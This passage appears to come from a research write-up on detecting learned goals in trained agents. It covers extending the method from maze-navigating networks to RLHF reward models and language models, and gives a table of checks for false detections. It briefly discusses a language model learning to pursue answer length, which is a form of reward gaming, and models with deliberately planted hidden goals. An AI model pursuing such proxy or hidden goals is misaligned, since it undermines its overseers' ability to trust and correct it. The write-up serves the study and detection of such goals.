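In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and a language model is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Elliott and colleagues point out that their method could apply to this process, with a prompt as the starting state and an answer as the episode. Researchers could make certain prompts more common or change the rewards for them.

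The reward model would be an easier place to start, because it trains on a fixed set of comparisons with an ordinary loss. It also trains on relatively little data, so the free energy formula suggests it would learn simple solutions, such as a preference for long answers. To test for this, researchers could slightly increase the share of comparisons in which the shorter answer is better. The observable could be the difference in score between a long and a short version of the same answer. A strong response in one component would suggest where to intervene. But the reward model only gives scores, so researchers would have to check separately whether the language model had learned to pursue length.

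For the language model, the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. The mouse experiments kept 1,000 samples from each of five chains for every component. If each sampled language model needed 1,000 answers for a reasonable estimate of its regret, one component would require 5 million answers. Researchers could instead reuse old answers, weighting each by how much more or less likely the sampled model is to write it than the model that produced it. But these weights soon become extreme. If every token in a 500-token answer becomes 1 per cent more likely, the whole answer becomes about 145 times more likely. Elliott and colleagues suggest looking for substitutes for regret that take less computation, such as a learned estimate of future reward or a quantity calculated token by token.

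The theory would need work too, because the regret in the theorem comes from a reward that does not depend on the policy, while RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, which changes with the policy being trained. Researchers would also have to choose which prompts to measure on, and the mouse experiments showed that a similar choice can make clusters appear or disappear.

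The greatest difficulty may be finding suitable comparison models. Researchers would need models trained to pursue different outcomes but matched as closely as possible in ability and training data, and they would need to test them in many situations. Models with planted goals, such as some in AuditBench, could provide a first test, though success with them wouldn't guarantee that the method works on goals that arise by accident.

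### Signs that a claimed detection is mistaken

| Sign | Likely problem | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that seek different outcomes get the same value | The measurement doesn't identify an outcome | Swap rows and columns throughout the mouse's network and measure again |
| The result depends on watching the agent where its goals conflict | The measurement adds nothing to a behavioural test | Predict the behaviour before moving the cheese |
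| A lookup table shows the same response | The response belongs to the learning process | Train a table on the same task and compare responses across positions of the cheese |
| A network that only locates the cheese shows the same structure | The structure represents information, not a goal | Measure the same components in both networks |
| The structure appears only with certain starting weights | It is an accident of one group of networks | Retrain from many starting points |
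| Shuffled measurements predict the goal equally well | Regret, weight size or training time explains the result | Repeat the prediction with shuffled susceptibilities |
| The structure disappears when the sampler disturbs the weights less | The measurement describes damaged networks | Repeat it at several sampling strengths |
| Editing the structure leaves the agent wandering or stuck | The edit removed a skill | Compare the lengths of the agent's routes before and after |
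| The agent goes to a new place only because it seems to see cheese there | The edit changed a belief | Test whether it still responds to real cheese in other ways |
| New training data change the behaviour, but the coefficients don't move as predicted | The intervention worked for another reason | Measure both solutions on the new data and include an unrelated change of the same size |
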